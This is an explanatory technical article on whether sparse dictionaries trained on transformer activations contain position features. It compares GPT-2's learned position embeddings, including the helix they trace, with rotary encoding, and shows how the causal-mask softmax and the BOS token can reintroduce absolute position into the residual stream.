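# Position features in sparse dictionaries under learned and rotary position encodings

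## How position enters a transformer, and what a sparse dictionary sees

A position feature is an element of a sparse dictionary whose activation depends mainly on where a token stands in a text, and hardly at all on which token it is. Sparse dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people can understand. A language model's internal activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers. A sparse dictionary approximates each list as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction has its own meaning. Researchers who train dictionaries on GPT-2, the model OpenAI released in 2019, find position features among them. Most open models since then track word order by a different method, and a common view is that their dictionaries should contain no position features.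 Whether that is right depends on where position enters the computation and how much of the computation a dictionary covers.

### The residual stream and attention

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a trained vector for each, called its token embedding. The model then keeps one running vector at every token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer computes something from a linear projection of this vector and adds the result back. The vector at any depth therefore equals the token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Information in the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so it is available both to later layers and to anyone who trains a dictionary on the vectors.

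Transformers alternate two kinds of layer. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. An attention layer moves information between positions, by means of several attention heads that run in parallel. From the stream vector x_i at position i, a head computes three shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

query q_i = W_Q x_i, key k_i = W_K x_i, value v_i = W_V x_i

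The attention score for a token at i looking at a token at j is the dot product s_ij = q_i^T k_j. (Implementations also divide by a constant, which the formulas here leave out.) A softmax then turns the scores in each row into positive weights that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Finally, the head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O, and writes the product into the stream at i. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine which positions the head attends to, separate cleanly from the values and output matrix, which determine what information it moves.

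A model that learns to predict the next token must not use later tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the score to −∞ whenever j is greater than i, and the softmax turns −∞ into a weight of zero. Each token can therefore attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the token at position 0 can attend only to itself. Many models place a fixed token there, the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that Llama and Mistral models get a BOS token automatically but Qwen models do not, so position 0 in Qwen holds whatever token the text begins with.

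The score formula depends on i and j only through x_i and x_j. If those vectors held only token embeddings, a head in the first layer would give the pair "Sally" and "Aunt" the same score whether one word or a thousand separated them. Designers therefore have to add position information, and they have tried doing so in several places.

### Adding position to the stream, or rotating queries and keys

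The simplest way is to add it at the very start. In the first GPT, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, presented in 2018, the input to the first layer is h_0 = U W_e + W_p, where U stands for the tokens of the context, W_e for the table of token embeddings and W_p for a table of position embeddings. For a single token this comes to

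x_i = e_i + p_i

with e_i the embedding of the token at position i and p_i a vector that belongs to position i whatever the token. The original transformer used fixed sine and cosine waves for p_i. Radford and colleagues let training choose the numbers instead, one vector of 768 numbers for each of 512 positions. GPT-2 keeps the scheme and extends it to 1,024 positions. GPT-3 uses learned embeddings too, as EleutherAI, an open research group, notes in its 2021 introduction to rotary encodings.

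Under this scheme, the word "Aunt" enters the first layer as different vectors at positions 5 and 17, and the difference is exactly p_5 − p_17. The position vectors pass through W_Q, W_K and W_V along with the word embedding, so position can influence where a head attends, and the head can also copy position information from one token to another as part of the value.

An engineering problem shows how firmly position sits in the stream of such a model. Press, Smith and Lewis (2020), in *Shortformer*, wanted to store the vectors computed for one stretch of text and reuse them while the model read the next stretch. With position added at the start they could not, because a vector computed near the end of one stretch would carry the wrong position when it turned up near the beginning of another. Their remedy was to leave the token embeddings alone and add position vectors at each layer to the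 inputs of the queries and keys, but not to those of the values:

key = X + P, query = X + P, value = X

Here X is the matrix of stream vectors and P is the matrix of position vectors. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, and the values now contain no explicit position information, so the output contains none either. Press and colleagues note that the output can still depend on position, because the weights in the sum do. Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in the small models they analyzed, so interpretability research has worked with this intermediate design from early on.

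Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced, also acts on queries and keys alone, but it multiplies where the other designs add. Take a query of d numbers and group them into d/2 pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane. At position i, rotate pair number r (counting from 0) by the angle i·θ_r, where θ_r = 10000^(−2r/d), and do the same to the keys with their own positions. Written as a matrix, the whole operation is R(i), with small two-by-two rotations along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score becomes

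(R(i) q_i)^T (R(j) k_j) = q_i^T R(i)^T R(j) k_j = q_i^T R(j − i) k_j

The last step holds because turning back by i steps and then forward by j steps is the same as turning by j − i steps. For a single pair of dimensions, where the query and key have lengths |q| and |k| and the angle from query to key is φ, the contribution to the score is |q||k| cos(φ + (j − i)θ_r). Moving both tokens a hundred places to the right therefore leaves this contribution unchanged. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it completes a circle about every six tokens. In a head with 128 dimensions, the slowest pair takes roughly 54,000 tokens.

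The angle grows in proportion to position. EleutherAI derives this from the requirement that the score depend only on the query, the key and their relative offset, which is the distance between the two tokens. Any two neighbouring positions have an offset of one, so the angle must increase by the same amount at every step. Since the angle starts at zero, it equals a constant times the position.

For dictionaries, it matters that the rotation leaves the residual stream unmodified, as Ruscio and colleagues put it. The model computes q_i and k_i from the stream, rotates them, and uses the results only to take dot products. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes out the full sequence of steps for a rotary attention layer, in which the values are not rotated. The first layer receives token embeddings with no position added, so "Aunt" at position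 5 and "Aunt" at position 17 start out as the same vector. Every attention layer has to apply the rotation again because no trace of the encoding is left in the stream.

Rotary encoding spread because it worked well. EleutherAI compared it with learned embeddings in otherwise matched models. At about 125 million parameters, trained on a collection of web text, the rotary model reached a validation loss of 2.759 and the learned-embedding model 2.809. At about 1.4 billion parameters, on a larger and more mixed collection, the losses were 2.173 with rotary encoding and 2.240 with learned embeddings. Ruscio and colleagues call rotary encoding the dominant choice in open-source language models, and Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma all use it. GPT-2, still a favourite subject of interpretability research, uses learned embeddings and is therefore unrepresentative of the models people now want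 to understand.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct the same activation it reads. In the version of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an encoder computes how active each feature n is on an activation vector x,

f_n(x) = ReLU(w_n · (x − b_d) + b_n)

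and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the active features,

x̂ = b_d + Σ_n f_n(x) d_n

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, w_n is the encoder's vector for the feature, d_n is the direction the feature stands for, and b_d and b_n are trained offsets. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_n f_n(x)

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. The penalty is what makes the dictionary sparse: a feature has to reduce the error by enough to pay for being active. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, in sizes from 512 features to 131,072. They remark that the same decomposition would apply to the residual stream, and it is dictionaries on the stream that bear most directly on position.

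Suppose we train such an autoencoder on the input to GPT-2's first layer, where every vector includes a position vector p_i. The offset b_d can absorb the average of the position vectors, but variation around that average adds to the reconstruction error unless features capture it. If capturing it reduces the error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty, the dictionary will learn position features. Position features would also reduce reconstruction error in a rotary model wherever its activations varied with position.

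A transcoder also has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty, but it reads an MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output. It serves as a more interpretable substitute for the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its encoder replaces the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. The sparsity penalty for each feature is tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a), where a is the feature's activation, ‖W_dec‖ is the length of its combined decoder vectors and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty grows little when an already strong activation increases. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features.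 When its predictions replaced all the MLP outputs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions.

An SAE trained on the residual stream is penalized for errors in reconstructing any component of the stream, whether or not the model uses it, while a transcoder is penalized only for errors in predicting the MLP's output. If the stream carries position information but the MLP ignores it, a position feature would not reduce the transcoder's loss. Finding no position features in a transcoder is therefore weaker evidence that the stream lacks position information than finding none in an SAE.

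### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues built their transcoders in order to draw attribution graphs. Such a graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the token embeddings, the output tokens under consideration, and error nodes for whatever the dictionary failed to capture. An edge from a source feature to a target feature has a weight equal to the source's activation times the strength of the linear connection between them, and the edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. For this sum to come out, the path between features must be linear, and attention is not. The remedy, which goes back to Elhage and colleagues, is frozen attention. One runs the model once and records every attention weight, then treats these numbers as constants while tracing influence. With the weights fixed, a head merely adds up values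 in known proportions. (The constants used for normalisation have to be frozen too.)

A graph with frozen attention cannot explain why a head attended where it did, because the attention pattern is taken as given. In a simple example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions Aunt Sally and some words later reaches "Aunt" again, and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has an edge from features on the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". This edge is correct but explains almost nothing. It leaves out that the head picked out "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, which is a fact about queries, keys and, on the face of it, position. Ameisen and colleagues report that this omission makes their graphs essentially useless on many prompts.

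Much recent work tries to fill the gap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* treats explaining why each head attends where it does as a crucial part of finding circuits, and looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular pair of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, still use dictionaries, and split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. They return to the Aunt Sally example and find heads that carry "Aunt" forward onto the "Sally" that follows it. In these heads, features for first names on the query side interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side. But a text may contain several titles, and the head has to attend to the right one. Kamath and colleagues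 expect position to matter here and leave the question for later work.

### Two forms of the claim

Kamath and colleagues developed their method for plain attention layers, where the score depends only on the two stream vectors. In a footnote to the same paper, they write that under rotary encoding, scores also depend on "positional information not present in the residual stream". The common view about rotary models can be drawn from this observation, but it goes further, holding that the stream contains no positional information for a dictionary to find. The two claims are easy to confuse and need separate treatment.

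The weak form of the claim is that rotary encoding does not itself add position information to the residual stream, which is true by definition.

At the input of the first layer, a dictionary trained on a rotary model has no positional directions to learn, because the vector there depends only on the token. Above the first layer, this holds only if no layer computes a token's position and writes it into the residual stream. The rotation formula does not guarantee this. It constrains how attention scores depend on position, but the stream receives what heads and MLPs produce after those scores have passed through a mask and a softmax. Ruscio and colleagues detect absolute position in the attention of three rotary models and trace part of it to the stream itself.

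A single feature that reliably follows a token's index in a rotary model, across texts with different wording, would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Finding no such feature in a dictionary would support the strong form only to the extent that the dictionary captures what is in the residual stream, and every dictionary misses some of it. If the strong form is right, anyone explaining a rotary model's attention can attribute every effect of position to the rotation; otherwise, features may account for some of those effects.

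## What follows from the architecture alone

Part of this question can be answered without experiments. The formulas for a transformer layer restrict what the residual stream can contain at each depth, and a dictionary trained at that depth can learn only from what the stream contains.

### The first layer of GPT-2

Substitute GPT-2's first-layer input, x_i = e_i + p_i, into the attention score, write M for the product W_Q^T W_K, and multiply out:

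s_ij = e_i^T M e_j + e_i^T M p_j + p_i^T M e_j + p_i^T M p_j

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) write out the same expansion in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. The token-token term depends only on the two tokens. The token-position term can make a given token attend to particular positions, whatever tokens are there, and the position-token term can make a given position attend more to particular tokens. The position-position term depends only on the two positions. A head can attend to the preceding token using this term alone if p_i^T M p_j is large when j = i − 1 and small otherwise.

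Nothing in the formula ties the pair (5, 4) to the pair (805, 804). A context of 1,024 tokens has 524,800 pairs with j ≤ i, and if a head treats all neighbours alike, that is because training arranged the position vectors so. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, who analyse scores with a similar four-way split, assume that the position-position values depend only on the relative offset, and they describe this as a working hypothesis. (GPT-2 also normalises each vector before computing queries and keys, and adds bias terms. Normalisation rescales all four terms of a given pair by the same factor, and the biases only add simpler terms, so the split survives.)

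The dictionary's side of the matter is simpler still. A feature's encoder takes a dot product with x_i, and the dot product of a sum is a sum of dot products:

w_n · (x_i − b_d) + b_n = w_n · e_i + w_n · p_i + constant

Before the ReLU, every feature's value at this point is exactly the sum of a token part and a position part. A feature is a position feature if w_n · p_i varies a lot over positions and w_n · e_i hardly varies over tokens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions, so there are more than 51 million possible input vectors. A dictionary with one feature per token and one per position could reconstruct any of them with two active features. Deeper in the network, the stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, but p_i remains part of the sum unless a layer cancels it.

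### The first layer of a rotary model

In a rotary model x_i = e_i at the same point, and the score has a single term:

s_ij = e_i^T W_Q^T R(j − i) W_K e_j

A feature's value before the ReLU is w_n · e_i plus a constant, so it takes one value for each vocabulary entry. The strong form of the claim is therefore exactly true here.

Some features of a dictionary trained here may still look like position features in ordinary text. A feature for the BOS token is active only at position 0, and a feature for a word that often opens documents will be active more often at early positions than at late ones. Both features depend only on the token, so their activations stay exactly the same if the token is moved to another position.

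### How position comes back through the softmax

The first attention layer adds a weighted sum of values to the stream, and this sum can depend on absolute position. Suppose that a head's scores follow the rotary ideal perfectly, so that s_ij = f(i − j) for some function f. The attention weight is then, as Ruscio and colleagues write it,

A_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ_{d=0..i} exp(f(d))

The numerator depends only on the relative offset. The denominator is a sum of i + 1 terms, one for each token that the causal mask leaves visible.

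The plainest case is a head that scores every token equally, say because its query matrix W_Q is zero. Rotating a zero vector leaves it at zero, so the rotary encoding makes no difference to this head. Each of the i + 1 visible tokens receives the weight 1/(i + 1). Let BOS stand at position 0, and let u be the vector that the head would write if it attended to BOS alone. The head's output at position i is

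a_i = u/(i + 1) + (1/(i + 1)) Σ_{j=1..i} W_O v_j

Since BOS is the same token in every text, u is always the same vector. Its coefficient is 0.5 at position 1, about 0.33 at position 2 and about 0.0099 at position 100. It falls by about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101, and by about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. The coefficient of one fixed direction therefore encodes absolute position, but more coarsely later in the text.

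The other tokens' values also enter the average and can obscure this signal. If each of them contributes a random amount along u, with a standard deviation of a tenth of u's length, the average at position 100 fluctuates by about 0.0099, which is about as large as the signal. The signal shrinks like 1/i but the fluctuation only like 1/√i, so the signal becomes harder to detect at later positions. To carry position far into a text, a head needs values that are almost zero along u for every token except BOS.

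Even a clean signal may be too weak for a sparse autoencoder. Suppose that nothing else lies along u, leave the dictionary's constant offset aside, and give one feature exactly this direction. With the loss that Bricken and colleagues used, training favours the activation f that minimises

(‖u‖/(i + 1) − f)² + λf

The minimum lies at f = ‖u‖/(i + 1) − λ/2, or at zero where that expression is negative. The feature is therefore inactive from the position where the signal has dropped to λ/2. If ‖u‖ = 50λ, that is position 99. Before then, the activation falls steadily as i grows, because it is a single ReLU applied to one shrinking coefficient. A feature that is active around position 500 and inactive on both sides would need at least two directions whose coefficients vary differently with position. Learned embeddings can provide as many such directions as are useful in training. The softmax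 provides this one direction with almost no learning, and it tends to produce features for the start of the text.

Ruscio and colleagues note that the effect dies out as i grows if the sum in the denominator converges. For example, if a head's unnormalised weight halves with each step back, its denominator is 1 at position 0, 1.5 at position 1, and within 0.1% of its limit by position 10. The equal-scoring head's denominator, by contrast, grows without limit.

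The rotation can also contribute position information once there is a landmark. The relative offset from any token to BOS is that token's absolute position, so if a head's score for BOS varies with the offset, it varies with absolute position. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes a related case in image models, which have no causal mask. Rotations there encode only offsets between patches, so absolute position needs an anchor, which is mostly the edge of the image. In a language model, the slow rotary pairs could in principle give better resolution far from the start than 1/(i + 1) does. A pair that turns by 0.001 radians per token changes its cosine by about 0.0008 per token around position 1,000. If the head gives BOS half its attention and the query and key have unit length in that pair, the weight on BOS changes by about 0.0002 per token, roughly two hundred times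 the change in a head that scores all tokens equally.

### Constructions that recover absolute position

Kazemnejad and colleagues used the equal-scoring head to prove that a causal transformer with no position encoding can recover each token's position. They chose weights for one head and one MLP in the first layer, and reserved three numbers in the stream vector. The first is 1 for every token, the second is 1 for BOS and 0 for everything else, and the third starts at 0. The keys copy the constant, so they are all equal and the head spreads its attention evenly. The values copy the BOS marker. The output matrix writes the result, which is 1/t for the t-th token (counting from 1), into the third slot. An MLP with enough neurons can approximate the function that turns 1/t into t, and the stream then contains the position itself.

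A second theorem shows that once t is in the stream, a later head can form a query that begins (1, −t) and a key that begins (i, 1), whose dot product contributes i − t to the score. A model with no position encoding can therefore compute relative offsets.

The first construction carries over to rotary models if W_Q is set to 0, which the proof allows. Rotation makes equal keys unequal, but with W_Q = 0 every score is zero regardless of the keys. So there are weights for a rotary transformer under which the stream contains absolute position after a single layer. This refutes the strong claim as a statement about what rotary architectures can do. The MLP must still recover t from 1/t, which gets harder as t grows. A small error ε in 1/t becomes an error of about t²ε in t, so telling position 1,000 from 1,001 requires 1/t to be accurate to within roughly one millionth.

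*Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on transformers with relative encodings that shows why BOS is essential to the argument. When such a model receives a sequence of identical tokens, all the values are equal. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so the weighted average is that same value at every position, even if the weights depend on position. The MLP maps equal inputs to equal outputs, so the next layer again receives identical vectors, and the output at the last position equals the output at the first. This reasoning requires only that the weights sum to one, so it covers rotary attention with a causal mask.

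Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *StableMask* by training models of 160 million parameters to answer 1, 2, 3 and so on when given a string of zeros. Accuracy was 96.7% with learned position embeddings and 25.3% with rotary encoding. They note that putting a BOS token in front is one way to avoid the failure, and that strings of identical tokens make up a tiny share of real data.

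Their own remedy is a different mask, and their paper contains a second existence proof that is easy to misread. StableMask fills the forbidden places in each row with made-up scores before the softmax and sets the resulting weights to zero afterwards. The remaining weights then sum to less than one early in the text and reach one only at the last position. A head that scores all real tokens equally and copies a constant 1 writes, at the i-th of n tokens,

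ξ_i = i / (i + Σ_{j=i..n−1} exp(−jγ))

where γ sets how fast the made-up scores decay. For γ = 0 this is simply i/n. An MLP can recover i from it, with no BOS token and only two reserved numbers in the stream. But the proof depends on rows that do not sum to one. Under the ordinary causal mask of Llama or Qwen, the same head would write 1 at every position. For those models the relevant proof is the one by Kazemnejad and colleagues.

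### Position without a direction of its own

Without BOS, and with varied tokens, the causal mask still leaves traces of position, though in a form that suits dictionaries badly. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, stripped the transformer down to one head per layer with no learned weights, no MLP and no position encoding. Its inputs are random vectors of length one. The first layer adds to each vector a weighted average of the vectors up to that point. For a token at i and an earlier one at j, the second-layer score is then

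g(i) / (h(i) h(j))

where h(j) is the length of the vector at j after the first layer, and g(i) is its dot product with any earlier vector, which turns out to depend on i alone. An average over more unrelated vectors is shorter, so h falls as j grows, and for a fixed i the score rises steadily towards nearby tokens. The differences are small. If the inputs are orthogonal on average, the formula gives the hundredth token a score of about 0.0095 for the first token and 0.0185 for the ninety-ninth. In simulations by Kim and colleagues the pattern grows stronger in the third and fourth layers. With rotary encoding added, the mask bends the purely relative pattern into one that depends on i and j separately, a distortion they also report in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B.

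Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found a similar result by feeding random vectors to a causal transformer with random weights and no position encoding. Its attention is nearly uniform, so the output at the m-th token is an average of m independent vectors, whose variance is proportional to 1/m. With the usual GPT-2 sizes, the variance is about 0.094 at the first token and 0.0009 at the hundredth. A small trained classifier could estimate token positions from the frozen network's outputs, and its estimates improved with the number of layers in the network. Chi and colleagues found the same decline in the lowest layer of a trained model without position encoding, but higher layers did not follow this pattern. Without a causal mask, every token averages over the whole text, so the variance is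 the same at every position.

In both settings the stream contains information about position, but no fixed direction has a coefficient that tracks position. The average vector over many random texts is zero at the hundredth token, as it is at the first. Position affects only how large the vectors are and how much they overlap. A nonlinear classifier can measure size, but an SAE feature starts from a projection onto one direction, and the average projection here does not change with position. So even if a classifier can read position from a rotary model's activations, a dictionary trained on them may not contain position features.

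Normalisation can turn a trace of position in a vector's length into a trace in its direction. Suppose that all token embeddings share a common component. Because attention weights sum to one, the first layer of the stripped-down model adds the same amount of this component at every position, exactly doubling it, while the length of the whole vector falls with position. Dividing by the length therefore makes the common component grow along the text. A dictionary would find a fixed direction that tracks position in the normalised vectors, but not in the raw stream.

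### From possible weights to trained weights

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them, and Kazemnejad and colleagues leave open what mechanism it learns in practice. They trained models without position encoding and found that the models' attention patterns most resembled those of models with T5's encoding, which adds a learned number to the attention score for each range of offsets. The patterns least resembled those of models with absolute position embeddings or rotary encoding.

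Gu and colleagues trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence. By the second theorem, a transformer without position encoding can represent relative offsets, but the one they trained reached 3.51% accuracy, compared with 92.64% for the rotary model.

Another of their experiments suggests that rotary training may even work against positional directions. They added absolute position vectors to the input of a rotary model, trained it on the same task, and then removed those vectors from the activations at one layer after another. Past the second layer, this hurt accuracy no more than removing random vectors of the same length. In a model with only absolute embeddings, removing the position vectors hurt accuracy more than the random control did. Gu and colleagues conclude that rotary attention suppresses positional directions in the activations,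 but the test does not support so strong a conclusion. Subtracting the original input vectors leaves in place any position signal that attention has written along a different direction, such as u in the example above. The task also rewards knowing a distance, which rotary attention provides directly, and gives the model no reason to track absolute position, although text might.

### Which dictionaries can pick it up

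How soon a position signal can reach a dictionary depends on the wiring of the block, the unit of one attention layer and one MLP that a transformer repeats. In a sequential block the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it:

x'_i = x_i + attention_i(x), then x''_i = x'_i + MLP(x'_i)

Kazemnejad and colleagues define their layers this way, and so does *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) for a rotary model with a causal mask. In a parallel block, attention and MLP both read the same input, and the block adds both results at once:

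x''_i = x_i + attention_i(x) + MLP(x_i)

Pythia, a family of rotary models that EleutherAI trained for research, uses parallel blocks. Its first MLP therefore receives only token embeddings, and its output depends only on the token. The strong claim holds exactly for a transcoder trained on this MLP, as it does for an SAE at the input to the first layer. In a sequential rotary model, the first MLP also receives attention output, which may carry positional information.

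| Where the dictionary sits | GPT-2 | Rotary, sequential block | Rotary, parallel block |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the input to the first layer | position present, from p_i | impossible | impossible |
| Transcoder on the first MLP, input side | position present | possible | impossible |
| Transcoder on the first MLP, output side | possible | possible | impossible |
| SAE on the stream after the first block | present unless cancelled | possible | possible |
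| Any dictionary in a later block | possible | possible | possible |

In a transcoder, a feature's encoder vector applies to the MLP's input and its decoder vector to the MLP's output. If a head writes u/(i + 1) into the stream, that contribution is part of the MLP's input only. If the MLP uses it as a condition, for instance to treat a capital letter differently near the start of a document, a feature may have an encoder vector with a large component along u and a decoder vector unrelated to position. A positional direction appears among the decoder vectors only if the MLP itself writes position, as when it converts 1/t to t. Searching for position features by decoder vectors alone can therefore miss every case in which the MLP uses position only as an input. Plotting each feature's activation against token position would catch these cases.

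In attribution graphs, the position signal appears in the edge weights. Suppose that a feature of the first MLP in a sequential rotary model reads u. With frozen attention, the graph contains an edge from the BOS embedding to this feature, and the edge's weight includes the factor 1/(i + 1). The edge is about fifty times as strong at position 1 as at position 100 solely because the frozen attention weights differ, since the BOS embedding, the head's matrices and the feature's encoder are the same at both positions.

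## Dictionaries trained on GPT-2

A dictionary trained on the input to GPT-2's first layer contains position features, as expected, because every vector there includes a position embedding. Researchers can check this unusually thoroughly because only a finite number of vectors can occur at that point. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) ran through the combinations of token and position for GPT-2 small, the 12-layer version of the model. They describe their July 2024 forum post as an informal note on a few days of work.

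### About fifty position features

The autoencoder they studied belongs to a set that Joseph Bloom trained and released, one for the input of each layer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls this set the de-facto reference release for GPT-2 small, so its quirks affect much other research. According to the release notes, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each autoencoder has 24,576 features, 32 for each of the 768 numbers in a stream vector, and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionary features, lists a context size of 128 tokens. The position embeddings p_128 to p_1023, seven-eighths of the total, therefore never occurred in the training data.

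Chughtai and Lau formed the sum e + p_i for every token embedding e and every position i. The first 128 positions alone give about 6.4 million such vectors. For each feature n they computed a position score,

score_n = max_i mean_e f_n(e + p_i)

that is, they averaged the feature's activation at each position over the whole vocabulary and took the largest of these averages. A feature that reaches 10 on one token and stays at zero on all others scores 10/50,257, or about 0.0002. A feature that reaches 1 at position 40 on every token scores 1. Because each token counts equally at each position, a feature for a word that often opens documents cannot pass for a feature of early positions, as it could in ordinary text. A feature with the same activation everywhere would also score highly, so one has to look at how the averages change with position as well.

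Only about 50 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, have high scores. The mean activation of a typical one rises and falls over a range of neighbouring positions and is zero elsewhere. At a given position, the activation varies little from token to token. Before the ReLU, the mean activation plotted against position is close to a sine wave, with only one crest above zero within the first 128 positions. Together, the features cover all 128 positions, but unevenly. Each of the first few positions has one or more features of its own, with strong activations. Later features are weaker and each covers several positions. Since the score favours strong features, a cutoff at 50 features could leave out some weak ones at later positions.

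These features could also depend on tokens, because the ReLU allows mixtures even though the token and position parts of a feature's value add. For example, a feature could be active only on "The" at position 1 if neither part alone were enough to cross the threshold. Chughtai and Lau expected one of the two parts to be zero for each feature, and found that this very nearly holds. (In their first version, they called position features and token features entirely disjoint, and in a later one, almost entirely disjoint.) For a fixed token, their plots show some features whose activations stay level across positions, along with weaker position features that turn on and off as the position changes. Their evidence is these plots, and they do not count the exceptions.

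### The helix behind the bumps

An earlier forum post, Yedidia's *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), analyzed the position embeddings directly, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions account for about 90% of the variance among GPT-2 small's position vectors, and in those three dimensions successive positions trace out a helix. Yedidia left out position 0, which is always an outlier, and position 1,023 also lies off the curve. Of nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five trained by Stanford researchers, all but GPT-2 XL have a clear helix. In OpenAI's models, the earliest positions stray from the helix, and the first few are further apart than the rest. This is consistent with the autoencoder having more features for these positions.

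Yedidia's scatter plot for GPT-2 small shows that the token embeddings lie mostly outside these three dimensions, which helps explain why token and position features separate so well. If an encoder vector w_n lies in the three-dimensional subspace, w_n · e is almost the same for all tokens, so the feature depends almost entirely on position.

It is less clear why training produces a helix. Write an ideal one as

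p_i = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, hi)

where r is the radius, ω the angle per position and h the rise per position. The dot product of two position vectors is then

p_i · p_j = r² cos(ω(i − j)) + h² ij

The first term depends only on the relative offset and has the same form as the contribution of one rotary pair. Commenters on the post suggested that the helix is useful because looking back a fixed number of tokens becomes the same rotation and shift at every position. A straight line would need only a fixed shift, but GPT-2 normalises each vector before attention, and a line with 1,024 well-separated points has to be long, whereas a coil can fit in a small region. Gibson (2025), in another short forum post, shows that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and argues that steady lengths may help models limit the effects of normalisation. These explanations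 for the helix are plausible, but nobody in the work discussed here tested them by changing the normalisation and retraining the model.

### Why there are fewer features than positions

Chughtai and Lau give two reasons why the autoencoder does not learn one feature per position: neighbouring position vectors are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages highly similar features.

The helix illustrates the first reason. Suppose it completes about two turns in 1,024 positions, so that neighbours are 0.0123 radians apart around the circle. An encoder vector that points straight at position 110 gives an output at positions 109 and 111 that is within 0.01% of its peak, and even ten positions away the output is within 0.8% of the peak. For the feature to be active only at position 110, its threshold would have to fall inside that 0.01% gap, and a tiny contribution from the token embedding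 would then switch it on or off. A feature that covers a range of positions is much less sensitive to such contributions.

The second reason needs a qualification. The penalty applies to the total activation on each vector, not to the number of features in the dictionary. If each position activated only a feature of its own, the total would be about the same as with shared features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the penalty can even favour finer splitting. Where two features combine to reproduce a vector, a single feature pointing straight at it needs less total activation. In a wide enough dictionary, the best solution therefore has one feature for each ray, which is a direction from the dictionary's offset along which data lie. Points on a straight line through the offset need at most two features, but on a helix nearly every position lies on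 its own ray.

Dorrell proves this for an idealised dictionary that can choose its activations freely. A real autoencoder has to compute them with one linear projection and a ReLU per feature, so it faces the problem of the narrow threshold. This one also has only 24,576 features for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each feature it uses for position leaves one fewer for tokens. These two constraints probably explain the coarse position features better than the penalty alone does. Chughtai and Lau predict that the number of position features will grow regularly as dictionaries get wider. Dorrell's result also suggests growth, but counting position features in dictionaries of different widths would be a more direct test.

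A list of these features leaves out the helix. Even if each feature were accurately labeled with its range, such as "positions 60 to 75", the labels would not show that the directions for neighboring ranges lie close together, or that the curve coils. Chughtai and Lau raise this objection to their own result, and add that printing the dictionary's whole matrix of directions would not be an explanation either. The ranges also blur the difference between adjacent positions, which is a problem when explaining a head that attends to the preceding token.

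### Beyond position 128

Chughtai and Lau report that on contexts longer than those the autoencoder was trained on, its reconstructions of later vectors are significantly worse than random vectors of similar norm. At late positions, features for much earlier positions become active. Token features have stable activations up to position 128 and noisy ones after it, and some become active on unrelated tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" is also active on the word fragment "leep" when it comes late in a context.

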